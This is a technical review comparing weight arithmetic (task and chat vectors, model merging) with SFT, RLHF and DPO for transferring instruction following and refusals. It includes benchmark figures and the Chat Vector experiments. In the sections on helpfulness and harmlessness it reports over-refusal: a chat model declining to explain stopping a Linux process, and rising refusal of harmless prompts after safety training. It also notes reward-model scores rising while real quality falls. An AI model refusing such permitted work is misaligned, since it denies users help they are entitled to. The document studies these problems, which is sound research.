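# Aligning language models by weight arithmetic compared with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF: what is transferred and what is guaranteed

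## Training an assistant, and arithmetic on its weights

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). What the network computes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers used in the multiplications and additions that turn input into output. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida and many dated fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, answered in two sentences and stopped.

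Developers usually close this gap with more training. They show the model good answers, then train it to favor the answers that people prefer. Another method takes less computation. A model's weights, also called parameters, are a list of numbers, and models of the same shape have lists of the same length. Anyone who has two such models can therefore subtract one's weights from the other's and add the difference to a third. Researchers have studied whether this can transfer instruction following and harmlessness, or whether each model needs its own training, mostly in open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download.

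### Training by demonstration and by preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes in a base model and a set of prompts with the desired answers. Out comes a model that answers in the same manner. The training lowers this loss:

L_SFT(θ) = −E_(x,y)∼D [ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, D is the dataset, x is a prompt and y is its answer in the dataset. The answer's token at position t is y_t, and the tokens before it are y_<t. The model with weights θ assigns probability π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) to that token. Σ_t sums over the answer's tokens, and E averages over the dataset. A demonstrated token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

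Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction, as Lambert points out. The data differ, and only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, so the model does not learn to write users' questions. The model's behavior can change quickly. In one of Lambert's exercises, a base model with a billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and stops.

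SFT has a plain limit: it shows the model what to imitate and never what to avoid. Comparisons between answers carry that second kind of information. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the pipeline that became the standard one, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. After SFT on some 13,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for a set of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r(x, y). The fit rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

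P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that people pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then turns the SFT model into the assistant, using the reward model and a further 31,000 prompts without answers. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the training signal is noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the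 choices of people outside their training data with about 70% accuracy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a suitable loss on the pairs themselves pursues the same objective. The method takes in an SFT model and a fixed set of better and worse answers, and puts out a model trained on them directly:

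L_DPO(π_θ; π_ref) = −E_(x,y_w,y_l)∼D [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The preferred answer is y_w and the other is y_l. D is now a set of such pairs with their prompts, σ is the same function as above, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability of a whole answer under the model in training. π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer while halving that of the worse, the difference inside σ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders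 wrongly change the weights most.

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the worse answer's falling further, and that the freed probability may go to answers that are not in the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run.

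Leading models now go through many rounds of such training, along with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some developers also combine weights along the way. Lambert cites Cohere's Command A, whose developers trained specialist models and then merged them. So weight arithmetic can be a step within a training recipe as well as a substitute for one.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as things to measure

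The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness, in their usual form, come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt to do the task or answer the question, as long as this does no harm. It asks for details it needs and, ideally, redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory. It politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, ideally even when the request is disguised, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

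Askell and colleagues acknowledged that these criteria are partly subjective, and that what counts as harm depends on the culture, the person asking and the setting. The criteria also conflict with each other. For example, an assistant that helps someone build a bomb harms the people the bomb is meant for. A "harmlessness" score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

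For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first asked their contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They asked instead whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class, or contained sexual or violent content. They also deliberately had the contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

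Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use models to score answers instead. To measure helpfulness, they average the scores from a reward model or use a judge model, a second language model instructed to grade answers or pick the better of two. A reward model's score can keep rising during training after real quality has begun to drop, and judges such as GPT-4 tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, as Lambert reports. When training is compared with arithmetic, a reward model's score will therefore tend to overstate the merits of whichever method used that reward model, or a closely related one, in training.

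Researchers usually measure harmlessness with a list of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model fulfils, so lower is better. A judge model often decides which requests count as fulfilled. A model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero, but is useless. Milder forms of this fault were common in the chat models of 2023. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) and the assistant declines on ethical grounds.

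Over-refusal tests measure this by counting how many harmless but risky-looking prompts a model declines. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists XSTest, OKTest, PHTest and OR-Bench among them. It also points out that these tests take each prompt on its own, so they miss cases where a harmless rewording turns an answer into a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" and attribute part of the problem to stock refusal sentences in the training data, which push a model to rely on surface cues. When they trained only on the explanations, without the stock sentences, false refusals fell and safety remained comparable.

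Safety training can raise a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests together. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), the original model fully refused 26.23% of a set of hard but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, and the version after SFT refused 39.88%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which audited 21 models with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, found almost no correlation (−0.032) across models between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, though 21 models are too few to exclude a moderate correlation in either direction. One of the models, Airavata, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, which shows that frequent refusal does not guarantee safety.

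Some researchers combine both rates into one figure. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses refusals on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test and on 500 ordinary requests to calculate an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were warranted) and recall (the share of harmful requests refused). This score can mislead, so reporting the two rates side by side is more informative. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives a respectable-looking F1 score of 0.67.

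### The task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the second method its vocabulary. Take a model before and after fine-tuning, with weights θ_pre and θ_ft. The task vector is the difference, weight by weight:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

To apply it to a model with weights θ, multiply it by a scaling coefficient λ and add:

θ_new = θ + λτ

With λ = 1 and θ = θ_pre, this gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. A λ between 0 and 1 moves the weights part of the way, and a negative λ moves them in the opposite direction. Several task vectors can be added at once. When the fine-tuned model is a complete chat model, the difference between its weights and the base model's is called a chat vector.

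An example with two weights illustrates the procedure. A base model has weights (1.0, 2.0), and the chat model made from it has weights (1.3, 1.8). The task vector is the difference, (0.3, −0.2). Someone else has trained the same base model further, for example on medical text, and its weights are now (1.1, 2.4). Adding the task vector to these weights gives (1.4, 2.2) with λ = 1 and (1.25, 2.3) with λ = 0.5. Subtracting the full task vector gives (0.8, 2.6).

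The further training also has a task vector, (0.1, 0.4), and adding it to the chat model gives the same result, (1.4, 2.2). That result is equally the medical model with chat behaviour added and the chat model with medical knowledge added.

Adding two task vectors adds their weight changes exactly, but the resulting changes in output may not add. In a simple example, a network's output is the product of its two weights. The base model gives 2.00, the chat model 2.34 and the medical model 2.64, so the separate changes are 0.34 and 0.64. If these changes added, the combined model would give 2.98, but it gives 3.08. The definition of a task vector does not guarantee that such discrepancies stay small in a real network, with billions of weights and many layers, so this has to be tested by experiment.

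In their first experiments, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic internet comments. A classifier then marked 57% of its outputs as toxic, up from 4.8%. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the toxic share fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the closest thing in the experiment to SFT on good examples, did worse, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. Adding task vectors also worked for image classifiers. One model with two vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and one with eight kept 91.2%. None of these experiments involved an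 assistant, and GPT-2 had no refusals to preserve. A low rate of toxic text is also much narrower than harmlessness in Askell and colleagues' sense.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if the models have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The models must also share a common ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain this requirement by the order of a network's hidden units, the computing elements inside each layer. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the network computing exactly what it did before. A network with L layers of n units each has (n!)^L such equivalent arrangements, and training from a random start settles on one of them by chance.

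Suppose that in one network unit 1 responds to questions and unit 2 to insults, and that an independently trained network has them the other way round. Averaging the weights gives two units that each respond weakly to both, so the average performs badly even if the two networks were equally good. Fine-tuning from a shared base model avoids this, because the units keep the roles they acquired in the original training. It also tends to keep the models' weights close together. Song and Zheng give a bound under which the harm from averaging two trained models grows at most with the square of the distance between their weights, provided the loss is smooth. The bound does not directly cover the earlier example, in which a task vector is added to a third model that has independently moved away from the base model.

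Ilharco and colleagues used models with the same starting weights in all their experiments. Later methods have loosened this condition by first matching up the units of unrelated networks, but a shared base is still the norm for language models. This is convenient because people publish many models fine-tuned from a few popular bases.

### Where the difference comes from

Weight arithmetic requires almost no training by the person who does the adding, only some held-out data for choosing λ. But the numbers being added, such as (0.3, −0.2), come from earlier training. A chat vector depends on the demonstrations, the rankings, and the SFT, RLHF or DPO runs that turned a base model into an assistant, and even the subtraction of toxicity from GPT-2 began with a training run on toxic comments. The method moves the results of training to another model or reuses them, and it has no other source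 of good behaviour. It also carries over the choices made in the original training. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. Anyone who adds a difference made that way adopts those people's view of what is helpful and what is harmful, usually without having seen the instructions they worked from.

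## When adding weight differences has predictable effects

The effects of two task vectors need not add up, but adding the vectors often works. This is partly because a smooth function is approximately linear close to any starting point, so the effects of small steps from that point approximately add. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way from the base model, so task vectors may stay within the region where this approximation holds.

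### The first-order account

Fix one input, and let f(θ) be one number that the network computes for it, such as the score of a particular next token. For a small task vector τ,

f(θ + τ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·τ

The gradient ∇f(θ) lists how fast f changes as each weight increases. The dot product multiplies each of these rates by the change in that weight and sums the results. With two task vectors the formula becomes

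f(θ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·τ₁ + ∇f(θ)·τ₂

so each vector contributes exactly what it would contribute alone. The approximation leaves out the second-order terms:

½ τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½ τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for a pair of weights measures how much raising one weight changes the effect of raising the other. The terms that contain the same vector twice are the second-order part of that vector's own effect, and they are present even when it is added alone. The cross-term τ₁ᵀHτ₂ appears only when both vectors are added, and it makes their combined effect differ from the sum of their separate effects.

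Two weights are enough to show that the effects of weight differences don't always add. Let f = w₁·w₂, starting at (1, 1), where f is 1. Raising either weight by 1 increases f by 1, but raising both increases it by 3. The extra 1 is the cross-term, the product of the two changes. With steps of 0.1, each weight alone adds 0.1 and both together add 0.21, so the cross-term shrinks from a third of the total change to about a twentieth. The cross-term also produces the discrepancy of 0.10 in the earlier example of a chat model and a medical model, where it is 0.3 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × 0.1.

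### A test of the linear explanation

A real network multiplies weights together through many layers, so it has cross-terms everywhere. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether fine-tuning nevertheless stays in the nearly linear region. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks. They then replaced each network with its first-order expansion around the pretrained weights and inserted the ordinary task vectors. If the linear explanation were right, this should have changed little.

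With all eight task vectors added, the smallest linearised network averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary network and 48.4% for the pretrained model. Ordinary networks evidently depend on their nonlinear terms even when several task vectors are added, but adding the vectors still improves their accuracy.

The researchers also fine-tuned the linearised networks directly, so that training could fit the vectors to the linear model. Adding eight of these vectors gave higher accuracy than ordinary task arithmetic, with 76.5% against 71.4% in the smallest model and 88.5% against 85.1% in the largest. Subtracting a task's vector also worked better. In the largest model, it cut accuracy on that task to 7.9% on average, compared with 18.0% for the ordinary network, at the same accuracy on a control task.

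But even the smallest of these linearised models kept only 85.4% of the accuracy it had with one vector at a time. Accuracy falls because a vector trained on traffic signs also changes the outputs for cars. This happens even though the vectors' effects on a linear model's output add exactly, since exact addition includes the unwanted changes in full.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement. Let D₁ and D₂ be the inputs that belong to two tasks, with no overlap, and let α₁ and α₂ be scaling coefficients. The network is disentangled for the two task vectors if

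f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for every x in D₁

and likewise for D₂, while inputs outside both sets get the same output as before. In other words, each vector changes the outputs on its own inputs and nowhere else. The network may be as nonlinear as it likes on those inputs. It may also be bad at the task, since the condition concerns separation and not quality.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how closely a real network meets this condition by comparing its predictions on each task's images with one vector added and with two. Few predictions differed near the pretrained weights, but many did once both coefficients exceeded 1. Linearised networks stayed disentangled over a wider range of coefficients. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* adds that linearising a network does not by itself ensure disentanglement, which is consistent with the losses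 above.

The separation seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers started from random weights, the smallest network still averaged 48.5% accuracy after fine-tuning on one task at a time. Adding the resulting vectors gave 5.5%, about what the untrained network scored.

The definition of disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, as with photographs of cars and images of handwritten digits. An assistant's tasks can overlap. A chat vector is supposed to change the answer to nearly every prompt, and a harmful medical question falls under both medical training and refusal training. The definition does not specify which vector should determine the answer to such a question.

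### Straight paths of low loss

Another line of work looks at the loss along the way from one model to another. Take two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and move in a straight line between them:

θ(a) = (1 − a)θ₁ + aθ₂, with a running from 0 to 1

Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises noticeably above that of the worse endpoint. Such a rise is called a barrier. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defined the property in a study of copies of one network trained with different random data orders. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reported that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights generally had no barrier between them, and that some models along the line were slightly better than both endpoints. The usual picture is that pretraining leaves the weights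 in a basin, a wide region of low loss, and fine-tuning moves them within it.

Adding weight differences does not always have predictable effects, even when the models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model could end up in a few separate low-loss basins. Matching up their hidden units did not put them in the same basin, so differences in the order of hidden units, which spoil averages of unrelated networks, probably did not cause the separation.

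A low-loss path between two fine-tuned models is good evidence that averaging them will work, but much weaker evidence that adding their task vectors at full strength will. The average, θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂, is the midpoint of the line between the models. The full sum, θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂, lies off that line and is twice as far from the base as the midpoint. The path studies also mostly measure loss on one task, whereas a useful merge needs low loss on several.

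In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins in language models too. Larger models tolerated random changes to their weights better, up to an edge beyond which their capabilities collapsed. But the loss rose sharply when the weights were changed in the worst directions. Task vectors come from training and are not random, so a model's tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that it will tolerate an added task vector.

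### How task vectors interfere

*Model Merging* (2026) acknowledges that interference has no settled formal definition and uses the term for any interaction between tasks that hinders merging. Most attempts to detect interference from the weights alone rely on opposed signs, unequal magnitudes or shared directions.

When two task vectors are averaged, how much of each change to a weight survives depends on the signs and sizes of the changes. If one vector changes a weight by +0.4 and the other by −0.4, the average change is 0, and both models lose what they learned there. If the changes are +0.4 and 0, the average is 0.2, so the first model's change is halved even though nothing opposed it. If both are +0.4, the average is 0.4 and nothing is lost. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure interference as the variance of the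 changes (the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean), which is 0.16, 0.04 and 0 in these three cases. They separate cancellation, where the signs are opposite, from other interference because a change made by only one model may hold knowledge that the other lacks.

Their measure has a limitation, which they point out: identical changes always score zero, whatever the shared change does to the model.

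Shared directions involve a whole layer's weight change, which is a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into ranked directions, each pairing a pattern in the layer's input with a pattern that the change adds to its output. If the strongest directions of two task vectors overlap, both changes respond to the same internal signal, and the merged layer responds to it twice or in two conflicting ways. *Model Merging* measures this overlap and reports that performance improved consistently as the overlap fell. Many merging methods try to remove one of these conflicts before adding the vectors.

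### Why a cosine near zero proves little

A popular shortcut is the cosine similarity of two task vectors, τ₁·τ₂ / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal). Ilharco and colleagues found cosines mostly between 0.01 and 0.06 for their image tasks, with larger values for similar tasks such as recognising digits in different datasets. *DivMerge* (2025) also reports near-zero values for language models and treats them as a sign of less interference.

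This reading fails in the two-weight example, where the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, yet a third of their joint effect on f = w₁·w₂ comes from their interaction. The cosine is zero whenever τ₁ᵀτ₂ is zero, but the interaction depends on τ₁ᵀHτ₂, which can still be nonzero.

Orthogonal weight changes can have the same effect. Suppose a layer's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and take the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If x₂ is zero in almost all real inputs, both changes add x₁ to the output on those inputs. More generally, according to *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), the relevant angle is weighted by the data, and ordinary orthogonality is enough only if all directions are weighted equally.

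Two random vectors with 7 billion entries typically have a cosine of around 0.00001 in size, so a cosine of 0.05 is far above chance. A cosine calculated over billions of weights can also hide a strong overlap in a few important directions. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, raises this caution about his own result. He trained two agents from an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, one on easy tasks and one on harder tasks. Their task vectors had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 despite a 65% overlap in the weights they changed, and the merged agents tied with one trained on both sets of tasks. However, the test had only 168 tasks, and the trained agents solved 12 to 16% of them, so a moderate loss from merging could have gone unnoticed.

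Direct comparisons suggest that the geometry of weight differences is a poor guide to how well models merge. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, using five methods. Neither cosine similarity nor any of three measures of sign and magnitude conflict correlated significantly with the accuracy lost, though 28 pairs may be too few to detect a weak correlation. The distance between the two models' hidden states (their internal activations on the same inputs) did correlate with the accuracy lost for four of the five methods. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, also found orthogonality a poor predictor of how adapters combine, but their merged models answered only about 1% of the questions correctly,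 so there was little variation in accuracy to predict.

### Measuring the interaction in outputs

If weights are a poor guide, one can run the models and see whether their effects add. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, did this for language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained adapters, small sets of added weights, on tasks such as mathematics, code and safe responses, and combined them in pairs at strengths from 0 to 1.2. For each combination they predicted the scores of the next token by adding the two separate effects:

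predicted scores = scores with τ₁ + scores with τ₂ − scores of the base model

They then measured how far the merged model's probabilities were from this prediction, as a percentage of how far they were from the base model's. The prediction uses each vector's actual effect at the given strength, including curvature, so the remaining difference is the vectors' joint effect.

The same two vectors can combine almost additively on some prompts and interact on others. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with all vectors scaled to the same length, the interaction on code prompts was 8.5% for code and safety and 2.5% for code and mathematics. On mathematics prompts, it was about 3% for both pairs. A random direction of equal length interacted with the code vectors by at most 0.5%, which supports the suspicion that random noise is a misleadingly easy test.

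The gap between the two pairs also depended on the wording around the prompt. On a public set of code prompts, it was 6.9 percentage points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the template used to train the adapters, but rose to 12.5 in a chat template that was not used in training. A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), traced the drop to the training template, which makes each vector's own effect much larger, so the interaction is a smaller share of the total but does not disappear. Testing a merged model only in its training format may therefore miss problems that appear in other formats. These figures are for the first token of each answer. Measured over whole reference answers, the gap on the public code prompts was smaller, at 3.7 points. When the merged models wrote complete programs, the pass rates were too noisy to show whether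 there was a gap. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the models with safety adapters refused anything.

### What the scaling coefficient does

In the second-order approximation, multiplying both task vectors by λ multiplies their first-order effects by λ and the cross-term by λ². Halving λ therefore halves the intended change and quarters the interaction, which makes the result weaker but more predictable. In the product example, the separate effects add 2 and the interaction adds 1 with full steps. With half-steps they add 1 and 0.25, taking f from 1 to 2.25.

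Lee and colleagues found that adding a large weight difference lowered a model's scores sharply, while adding a small one barely changed them. They scaled the task vectors of a mathematics model and a coding model, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, to equal length, averaged them, and multiplied the average by a coefficient c before adding it to the base model. The base model averaged 68.0% on six tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. The merged model averaged 49.5% with c = 0.5 and 28.8% with c = 1. When the researchers shrank the average to 2.2% of its length, the merged model scored 68.1% on the same tests and 62.2% on a coding test, compared with 62.8% for the base model on the coding test.

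The formula doesn't give the best coefficient, because the Hessian differs from input to input and higher-order terms also matter for steps as long as a real task vector. So people try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, as Ilharco and colleagues did. The criterion for "best" depends on the aim. For addition, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose the coefficient with the highest average accuracy; for subtraction, they chose the one that most reduced the unwanted skill while keeping 95% of the accuracy on a control task. In an assistant, the coefficient that maximises a helpfulness score may not preserve refusals, and poorly chosen test prompts can lead to a poor choice of coefficient.

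### Which merges fail

Merging models can drastically reduce accuracy on some tasks while only slightly reducing it on others. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% on a sentiment task, but from 78.9% to 19.7% on a yes-or-no task about pronouns, far worse than guessing. Across their experiments, the choice of tasks had a highly significant effect on the losses, but they detected no effect from the merging method.

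Researchers disagree about how much of a fine-tuned model's mergeability is fixed before merging. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats mergeability largely as a trait of each fine-tuned model. In its experiments, updates merged well if the base model already did well on the fine-tuning data, and highly mergeable updates stayed stable whatever they were merged with. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that mergeability depends on the partner tasks and the merging method. The best predictors in their experiments varied between settings, though alignment between the models' gradients was the most consistent. The two findings may be compatible, since a base model that already does well on the fine-tuning data probably needs a smaller change to learn the rest.

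Lee and colleagues offer the most practical way so far to predict whether a merge will be destructive. Their score for a merge of K models is c·√(I/K), where I is the average interference across the weights. They tested 22 merges from four model families, of which 7 were destructive and 15 harmless. A threshold on the score flagged 5 of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones, and 12 of 14 predictions made before testing were correct. Sign conflict was a misleading predictor, since the merge with the largest share of it, a combination of eight models, was harmless.

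In one of the misses, merging Qwen2.5-7B's coding model with its own instruction-tuned version cut the six-test average from 68.1% to 39.3%, although the score was far below the threshold. Evidently, even closely related models can merge badly. All these tests measure capability, and the researchers warn that merging might remove fragile safety training, an effect their score does not measure.

They also deliberately made a merge fail. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, and at first merging the two did no harm. Further training at five times the learning rate made each copy better in its own field, but the merged model then averaged 35.8%, compared with 56.1% for the base model.

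## Moving instruction following and refusals to another model

Adding a chat vector is a demanding use of weight arithmetic because the vector contains the weight changes from an assistant's entire post-training, people usually add it at full strength, and the model that receives it has often been trained further from the original base model. Post-training here means the SFT and preference training that follow text prediction. Developers try chat vectors to avoid the expense of collecting new post-training data. For example, Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, learned mostly from English text. A developer who wants to turn it into a Chinese assistant first trains it to predict Chinese text (continual pretraining) and, without a chat vector, then has to collect demonstrations and preference rankings in Chinese.

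In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the last step with weight addition. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had made from the base model by SFT and RLHF. They then added the difference, called the chat vector, at full strength to a Llama 2 model that they had trained further on Chinese text.

### Four routes to a Chinese assistant

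The main experiment used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. For SFT, the researchers used about 80,000 prompts and answers written by GPT-4, plus translation and summarization examples from news. They compared four procedures. Three trained the base model on the Chinese text, then applied SFT, the chat vector, or SFT followed by the chat vector. The fourth started with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already post-trained, then trained it on the Chinese text and applied SFT.

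In the table, the instruction score is out of 10, and the other columns give the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Route | Instruction score | Insults | Unfairness | Crime | Physical harm | Mental health | Privacy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text, SFT | 6.13 | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Base, Chinese text, vector | 7.03 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
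| Base, Chinese text, SFT, vector | 7.37 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Chinese text, SFT | 6.46 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |

The instruction score comes from the Vicuna benchmark, 80 varied questions that GPT-4 translated into Chinese. GPT-4 also graded the answers, on a scale where its own answers counted as 10. The vector alone scored 7.03 and SFT alone 6.13. Adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each question) lowered all four scores but did not change their order. GPT-4 had also written the SFT prompts and answers, so any bias in its grading probably helped SFT.

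To test safety, Huang and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each of seven categories of a Chinese test and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. On prompts about insults, 66.0% of answers were unsafe after SFT, 13.5% with the vector alone and 7.5% with both. On physical harm, however, the vector left 11 unsafe answers out of 200, compared with 3 after SFT. It left 3 on mental health and 10 on ethics, compared with 2 and 8 after SFT, but these differences are too small to mean much. SFT had already left few unsafe answers in these three categories, so the vector had little to remove.

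The vector had an advantage in this comparison because it carried Meta's safety training, whereas the SFT data covered general instructions, translation and summarization. The result shows that a transferred RLHF run can beat SFT that was not aimed at refusals, but leaves open how well SFT on Chinese refusals would have done.

A fairer comparison is between the two routes that use Meta's post-training, the Chinese text and the SFT. When Meta's post-training came first, 14.5% of answers about crime were unsafe and the instruction score was 6.46. When the vector was added last, 2.5% were unsafe and the score was 7.37. Order can matter because training, unlike pure addition, can overwrite what earlier steps did, and adding the vector at the end avoids that.

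These experiments do not compare the vector with RLHF in Chinese. The researchers had no human raters, and they could not build a matching RLHF baseline because Meta had not released the preference data behind Llama 2 Chat. They wrote that it remains unclear whether the vector can completely replace RLHF.

Their smaller experiments mostly support the same conclusion. A vector from Tülu 2 DPO, a Llama 2 assistant trained with DPO, scored 6.85 on the Chinese benchmark, so the method does not depend on Meta's recipe. A Korean Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the vector and 4.15 after SFT. On English questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.64 after SFT on Chinese and 7.04 with the vector, compared with 7.91 for Llama 2 Chat. The researchers also report that the model kept its knowledge, with 26.9% accuracy on a Chinese multiple-choice test, but guessing among the four options would score 25%,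 so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

### Safe answers in the wrong language

The low unsafe rates don't measure whether the model answered in the right language. An English refusal counts as safe, but it is a poor answer to someone who wrote in Chinese. With the vector alone, only 62.6% of the model's answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, compared with 99.9% after SFT. Huang and colleagues also added the same vector to Chinese-LLaMA, a separate 13-billion-parameter Llama adaptation, and only 20.9% of its safety answers were in Chinese.

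With the scaling coefficient halved, 99.9% of Chinese-LLaMA's safety answers were in Chinese, but more of them were unsafe. The unsafe rate rose from 2.5% to 47.5% for insults, from 0% to 28.5% for unfairness and from 0.5% to 17.0% for crime. The instruction score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. No strengths between half and full were tested.

Adding the vector at half strength worked well only after SFT. With both, Chinese-LLaMA answered entirely in Chinese, 1.5% of its answers on insults were unsafe, and it scored 7.89 for following instructions. SFT alone had already brought unsafe answers down to 5.0% and the score up to 7.58, well above the 7.07 from the vector alone. Most of the improvement in this model therefore came from SFT, and the vector added a modest amount.

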